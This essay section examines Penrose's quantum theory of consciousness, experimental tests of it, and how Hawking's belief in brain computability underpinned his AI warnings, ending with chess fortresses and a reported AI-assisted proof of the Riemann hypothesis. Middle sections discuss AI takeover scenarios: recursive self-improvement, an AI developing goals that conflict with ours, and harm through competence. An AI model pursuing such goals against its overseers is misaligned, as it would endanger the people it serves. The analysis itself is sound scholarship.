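Penrose had no biological mechanism for his theory when he finished *The Emperor's New Mind*. The American anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff read the book and wrote to him suggesting microtubules, which are tubes of the protein tubulin about 25 millionths of a millimetre across. They help cells keep their shape and divide, and in neurons they also serve as tracks for transporting materials.

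Hameroff and Penrose developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. In their review (2014), they propose that microtubules carry out coherent quantum processes, which regulate the activity of synapses and end in objective reduction. In 1996 they had estimated that about a billion tubulin molecules in superposition would collapse after half a second. In his reply to Cartwright, Penrose said that the quantum state might have to extend across tens of thousands of neurons and stay isolated for a good fraction of a second. He thought ordinary nerve signals disturb their surroundings too much for this.

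Nearly all animal and plant cells contain microtubules, but nobody thinks most of these cells are conscious. At a 2018 debate, which Penrose, Severino and colleagues (2022) published in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence*, Penrose pointed to the pyramidal cells of the cerebrum, which are rich in microtubules. The cerebellum has no pyramidal cells, and he believes it works unconsciously. This fits his theory, but the two regions are also wired very differently, which could explain the contrast without quantum physics.

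Hawking said he was no expert on the brain but found Penrose's idea very unlikely. He could not see how any part of the brain could be isolated enough to distinguish objective reduction from decoherence. He argued that a part that isolated would not interact with the rest of the brain quickly enough to take part in thinking. Shimony saw a related difficulty. Penrose wants the superposition to last, so that it can unify a person's experience, but also to collapse, so that the person sees a definite red or green light.

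Hawking's best-known criticism is that Penrose seemed to reason that consciousness is a mystery and quantum gravity is another, so they must be related. This is not quite fair, because Penrose connects them on the basis that he thinks both are non-computable. But without the Gödelian argument, there is little left to connect them. Penrose accepted that his case about the brain was weak, and said that understanding what happens there would take much more research in neurophysiology. According to Nautilus, he dismissed Hawking's criticism by saying that their real disagreement was about quantum mechanics.

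### Tests of the collapse

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had independently arrived at the same formula for the lifetime. In his version, collapse gives particles small random kicks, which make electrically charged particles emit radiation. In 2020, Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu, Angelo Bassi and colleagues published the results of a search for this radiation, using a germanium detector under about 1.4 kilometres of rock at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. They counted 576 photons in the relevant energy range and expected about 506 from ordinary radioactivity. If each nucleus's mass were as concentrated as Penrose had suggested, there would have been about 70,000.

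The result rules out Diósi's version unless each particle's mass is spread over at least half the width of a hydrogen atom, more than ten times as far as Penrose had suggested. Spreading the mass out makes E smaller, so many more tubulin molecules would have to stay in superposition together. In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and colleagues concluded that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on this simple kind of collapse.

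Penrose said in 2020 that he had never been comfortable with the random kicks, because they would change the total energy of the universe. He was working on a version of his theory that produces neither heat nor radiation, which the Gran Sasso result does not rule out. Physicists can still test it by putting a heavy enough object into superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. The paperback edition of Penrose's book includes a proposal for such an experiment. Penrose, William Marshall and others published a later version of the experiment in 2003, in which a single photon would push a tiny mirror into a superposition of moving and staying still. If the mirror collapsed by itself, the photon would lose its ability to interfere with itself.

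In 2025 Sebastian Pedalino, Markus Arndt and colleagues in Vienna observed interference in clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. Under Penrose's formula, such small clusters could stay in superposition for years, so the result is not evidence against his theory.

A successful test would show that Hawking was wrong about collapse, but not that collapse is non-computable. A computer with a source of random numbers can simulate Diósi's version. As with an animal's behaviour, no finite record of results could prove that a non-computable process produced them. To show that collapse is non-computable, physicists would need a successful theory that contained a non-computable law.

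### Tests in the brain

In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark quantified Hawking's worry about isolation. He calculated that nearby charged particles would destroy a superposition in a microtubule in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thinking takes place over thousandths to tenths of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. He had assumed that a disturbance travelling along the microtubule was in two places about 24 millionths of a millimetre apart. In Orch OR, the shapes of individual proteins are in superposition, and the distances are much smaller. After correcting for this and for the electrical properties of the proteins, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that surrounding ions and ordered water could shield the microtubules and make it last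 up to a thousand times longer, which would be enough for Orch OR. Their correction to the model is reasonable, but the thousandfold increase depends on shielding that nobody has shown to work in a living neuron.

Experiments have since found some quantum effects in microtubules. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules re-emit ultraviolet light more efficiently than separate tubulin molecules do, which they explained as a collective quantum effect. But the emission ends within billionths of a second and does not require any large mass to be in two places at once.

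Other researchers have studied anaesthetics, which remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's activity intact. Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues (2024) gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a large effect compared with the variation between animals. In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that this and other evidence supports a quantum theory of consciousness. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules affect how isoflurane works, but the drug could have changed transport or signalling in neurons by ordinary chemistry. Isoflurane also acts on several proteins in the cell membrane.

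An earlier experiment is harder to explain by ordinary chemistry. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues anaesthetised mice with different isotopes of xenon, which are chemically almost identical. The mice needed roughly 40% more of the isotopes whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property. If the result holds up, nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, but this would not show that microtubules or gravity are involved.

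None of these experiments bears on whether the mind is computable. Even a long-lived quantum state would at most make the brain a quantum computer, which is still limited to computable tasks.

### Consciousness and intelligence

Hawking was uneasy when people, especially theoretical physicists, talked about consciousness, because he thought nobody could measure it from outside. He wrote that if an alien arrived, he could not tell by talking to it whether it was self-aware or just a robot, so he preferred to discuss intelligence.

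Penrose does not think intelligence can be separated from consciousness. In his 2018 talk, he argued that "intelligence", as people normally use the word, implies understanding, and that understanding requires awareness. In an interview with the University of Oxford, he said that consciousness affects behaviour and is used for things that no computation can do. He told Times Higher Education in *The ascendancy of man* that computers can calculate better than people, but that knowing what a calculation means and what it is for requires understanding.

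This dispute is partly about words. If intelligence includes awareness by definition, then an unaware computer is not intelligent, however well it performs. Hawking could accept that and choose another word for the performance. The factual question is whether some tasks require awareness.

Penrose's favourite everyday examples come from chess. In his 1995 lectures he showed two positions that even mediocre players can handle but that defeated the computer Deep Thought. In one, a player only has to see that a wall of pawns will keep the opponent out. Two years later Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess can show that people and programs choose moves differently, but not that people do anything non-computable, because the game has finitely many positions and a computer with enough time and memory could play it perfectly.

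Hawking and Penrose therefore disagree about what computers can do, but only Penrose offers an account of what makes something conscious. If a computer matched people at every intellectual task, that would be strong evidence against Penrose, but Hawking would still have no way of telling whether it was aware. If consciousness depended on collapses in microtubules, Hawking would be wrong about the physics of the brain, but a computer might still match human intelligence by other means.

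## How did Hawking's view support his warnings about AI, and do the warnings need it?

Hawking believed that a computer can do whatever a brain can, which gave him a reason to expect that machines could one day outdo people. His warnings don't require a machine that can do everything a brain can, because a machine can be dangerous if it is good enough at particular tasks, such as fighting or designing better machines. Penrose's argument does not show that any of these tasks is beyond a computer.

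### Hawking's statements, 1996 to 2018

Hawking speculated that machines might succeed us before his exchange with Penrose about the mind appeared in print. In his lecture *Life in the Universe* (1996), he defined life as an ordered system that can sustain itself and reproduce, and counted computer viruses as alive. He argued that machines that mined other planets and built copies of themselves would be a new form of life. They could eventually replace life based on DNA, just as DNA may have replaced something earlier. His argument did not rely on comparing brains to computers.

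Hawking made that comparison at the White House in 1998, in *Science in the Next Millennium*. He said computers were then less complex than an earthworm's brain and showed no sign of intelligence. But he argued that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently. Intelligent computers could then presumably design better ones, though he expected little of this to happen within a hundred years. The argument assumes that sufficiently complex circuits can do whatever the brain's molecules do. Penrose denies this because he thinks the molecules take part in a process that no circuit can compute.

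By 2001 Hawking was more worried. The German magazine *Focus* asked him whether robots or genetically improved humans were more likely to succeed mankind, and several newspapers then reported that he wanted people to change their DNA to keep ahead of machines. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) includes his original English answer, and he gave the same answer to Roger Highfield (2001) of the *Daily Telegraph*. He said that genetic engineering takes about 18 years to show its effects, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over". He urgently recommended connecting computers directly to the brain, so that they would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

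Hawking's warnings became famous in 2014. He wrote an article that year for *The Independent*, titled *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to perform more advanced computations than human brains do. In a December interview, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

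Hawking returned to the earthworm from his 1997 chapter in a talk at a Google conference in May 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking AI speech*, likened the talk to "A Brief History of Intelligence". According to Tech Monitor, Hawking said that evolution rules out any qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a human's, so computers can in principle emulate human intelligence or improve on it.

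From 2016 he stated the premise in three slightly different ways:

- Opening a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, said there is "no deep difference" between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can.
- At the Web Summit conference in 2017 he said "no real difference", as Ingham reports in *The Rise of Powerful AI*.
- In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us* has "no significant difference", but now between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes.

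The change from "deep" to "real" makes little difference to the argument. The 2018 version is a different claim, because it compares how a brain and a computer work instead of what they can achieve. Only what they can achieve matters for the warnings, and things that work differently can achieve the same result, as birds and aeroplanes both fly. The 2018 version also relies on evolution to extend the conclusion from worms to people, and that step is no stronger than it was in 1997.

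Hawking may not have intended the change. He was still working on the book when he died, and his colleagues, family and estate completed it from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. In an introduction to Hawking (2018), the physicist Kip Thorne writes that the answer about AI, unlike six of the book's other nine answers, "cannot possibly be rooted solidly in his science".

### From "no deep difference" to "a will of its own"

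The 2016 speech gives the reasoning in its shortest form:

1. There is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve.
2. Computers can therefore, in theory, emulate human intelligence and exceed it.
3. In the future, an AI could develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours.

The first half of step 2 follows from step 1, but the second half does not. If brains and computers can achieve exactly the same things, a computer can exceed people only by being faster, remembering more or using better methods. It can't compute anything more in Turing's sense, since a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out by hand anything a computer does. Hawking had good reason to expect computers to exceed people in these ways, because nothing suggests that evolution has produced the best possible thinking device. The 2018 chapter points out that we are already cleverer than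 our ape-like ancestors.

Between steps 2 and 3, Hawking usually added that machines would improve themselves. He credited the idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better one, and so on. Hawking also told the *Financial Times* that AI could become a real danger if it could design improvements to itself, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.

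The premise implies that such a machine is possible, but not that it would improve quickly. Suppose the first doubling of its ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take less than two years, and only physical limits stop the growth. If each instead takes twice as long as the one before, ten doublings take more than a thousand years. Whether a brain is computable has no bearing on which case is closer to the truth.

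Hawking's explanation of step 3 does not require a conscious machine with desires. In the 2018 chapter, he attributes the risk to competence, not malice. Someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants, and a very capable AI could likewise harm people while pursuing some other goal. A "will" in this sense is only a goal that the machine pursues effectively. Step 3 also assumes that people may fail to give the machine the goals they intend. Step 1 does not support this assumption, which is about how well engineers can control what they build.

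Hawking's belief that computers could in theory be as intelligent as people did not imply when this would happen or how likely it was. He held that belief throughout, but his forecast changed. In 1998 he expected little to happen within a century, while in 2015 he thought computers were likely to overtake people within one. He based the later forecast on Moore's law, the observation that computers double in power every 18 months to two years. At the faster rate, they become about a million times more powerful in 30 years. But Moore's law describes hardware, and does not show when anyone will write a program that uses the hardware intelligently.

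In 2016 Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst event in human history, and that nobody yet knew which. In 2017 he added that AI might help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or destroy us. He did not give a probability of disaster. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, had said nearly the same thing as Hawking's 2017 remark to the BBC in 2014, though he was more hopeful than Hawking.

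### Accepting the premise without the fear, and the fear without the premise

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about what machines would be able to do. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) called Hawking's view of how fast machines were accelerating "essentially on target" and expected them to combine human pattern recognition with far greater speed and memory. But he did not think this outcome should be avoided, because he believed people could shape the technology to reflect human values. The two men differed about control, so the premise about what machines will be able to do is not enough to justify the warning.

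It is harder to say what follows if Penrose is right. In his introduction to the published version of the 2018 debate in Milan (Penrose and colleagues), the physicist Fabio Scardigli concludes that on Penrose's view there is no danger of intelligent machines taking over the world, and notes that Hawking held the opposite view. That conclusion is Scardigli's summary. In his own statements, such as the abstract of his 2019 talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* and the remarks reported in Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*, Penrose repeats that computers lack conscious understanding, which does not imply that they are safe.

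Scardigli's conclusion would follow only if a machine needed non-computable understanding to take over. Penrose's argument concerns a limit on which endless computations a program can recognise as endless. A struggle for control of an army or a power grid involves a finite number of decisions in a finite time, and some program would make each of them as well as any person could. Penrose could answer that nobody will find such a program because good decisions require understanding in practice, but that is a prediction about engineering that Gödel's theorem does not support.

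Penrose does not rule out artificial minds either. Scardigli reports that Penrose considered the possibility of building a conscious, intelligent device, which would have to use objective reduction instead of computation alone. Such a device would be an arrangement of particles, so Hawking's 2014 argument could apply to it even if his 2016 claim about computers were false.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop uses Penrose's argument against Hawking and still thinks AI is dangerous. Replying to Hawking's prediction that AI would redesign itself and supersede us, Bishop, in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, gives three reasons why computers will never reproduce the whole human mind:

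- They lack understanding. Bishop cites the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which following a program produces sensible answers in Chinese without any understanding of the language.
- They lack consciousness. Bishop argues that if running a program could make a robot conscious, there would have to be countless conscious minds everywhere, even in a cup of tea.
- They lack mathematical insight, as Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind*.

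In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop compares progress in AI to an ape trying to reach the moon by climbing trees. But he accepts that machines without human understanding could still threaten humanity. His main example is a pair of badly designed autonomous weapons systems that escalate a conflict because they do not understand the situation.

Several of Hawking's warnings do not depend on his view of the mind. He feared autonomous weapons, lost jobs and new ways for a few people to oppress many, and these dangers require only machines that do certain jobs well and cheaply. His prediction that machines would supersede us needs only a weaker version of that view. Machines would have to match people at research, planning and persuasion, but not necessarily match every insight of a mathematician.

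The machines Hawking warned about would not have to be conscious. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argue that evidence from neuroscience suggests intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience (*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, 2026). Tononi's theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, so a conventional computer could behave exactly like a person and have almost no experience. If so, Penrose is right to doubt that today's AI is conscious, but wrong to treat awareness as necessary for intelligent performance. Seth also thinks that building AI that merely seems conscious is a bad idea (*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, 2026). Whether a machine has experiences matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but has much less bearing on the harm it could do.

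### Chess

What machines have done is a better guide to what they can do than an argument about what is possible in theory. Penrose himself tested computers on chess. In his 1995 lectures he showed a position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop but cannot get through a wall of pawns. White only has to move the king about behind the wall to draw. The chess computer Deep Thought, playing White, captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game.

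Deep Thought chose moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reached, largely by counting pieces. Captures scored well, and the attack that followed was too many moves ahead for its search to reach. Modern programs search much further ahead and beat every human player, but positions like this remain a known weakness. Players call them fortresses. A program may play the right moves in one and still calculate that it is losing badly. In 2012, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko described a way for programs to recognize fortresses. In an ordinary winning position, the score usually rises as a program searches further ahead. In a fortress it stays about the same, which indicates that neither side is making progress.

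In 2017 the Penrose Institute published another fortress as a puzzle. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but the queen, rooks, king and pawns are all stuck. The bishops can move only on dark squares, and the white pawns are all on light squares. White can keep the king on light squares too, where no bishop can attack it, and the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

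Chess programs that rely on counting pieces misjudge this position, but a different program can correct this weakness because the reasoning that solves the puzzle is easy to compute. If White moves only the king and keeps it on light squares, there are at most 4,960 ways to place the three bishops and 32 squares for the king. An ordinary computer could check all of these arrangements, fewer than 160,000, almost instantly.

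### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test, because Penrose's argument begins there. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, used computer checks to confirm both the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

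The Riemann hypothesis can be written as a statement that a computation never stops, which is exactly the kind of statement in Penrose's argument. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is true if and only if every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A computer searching for a number that breaks the rule will never stop, and the proof establishes this.

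This does not refute the Gödelian argument, which takes any sound procedure for recognising endless computations and constructs one endless computation that the procedure misses. The procedure may still recognise countless others, including the one at issue here. In principle, a computer could always have found the proof by listing every theorem that follows from Lean's axioms until it reached the right one. Lean's own Gödel sentence is still unprovable in Lean if Lean is consistent.

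But blind search could never have found the proof in practice. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts just 100 characters long, and the proof is vastly longer. Something had to pick out promising ideas, which is much of what people mean by mathematical understanding, and a program on digital computers did a large part of this work. Such results make it much harder to believe that great proofs need something beyond computation, as a defender of Penrose could once have suggested.

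Penrose could still reply that people supplied the understanding, since Claude learned from mathematics that people had written and Alpöge guided the approach. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the guidance does not account for the whole proof. Human mathematicians also learn from earlier ones, so learning from others does not set Claude apart. Claude's use of human work does leave open whether a computer could have developed mathematics without any human examples.

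Before this proof appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had compared Penrose, in his blog post *LLMs and self-referentiality*, with Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) suggested that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. Penrose thought that Gödel's theorem and self-reference revealed something no program could capture. But Aaronson points out that engineers have built AIs that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, without building in any special capacity for self-reference. The systems can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss almost everything.

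This observation about design counts more against Hofstadter than against Penrose, whose argument applies to every program, however it was built. The systems' strong performance counts against Penrose. Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong about AI but allows that consciousness might still depend on exotic physics that brains can use and digital computers cannot. If so, Hawking was wrong about the brain, but the machines he warned about would be just as capable.
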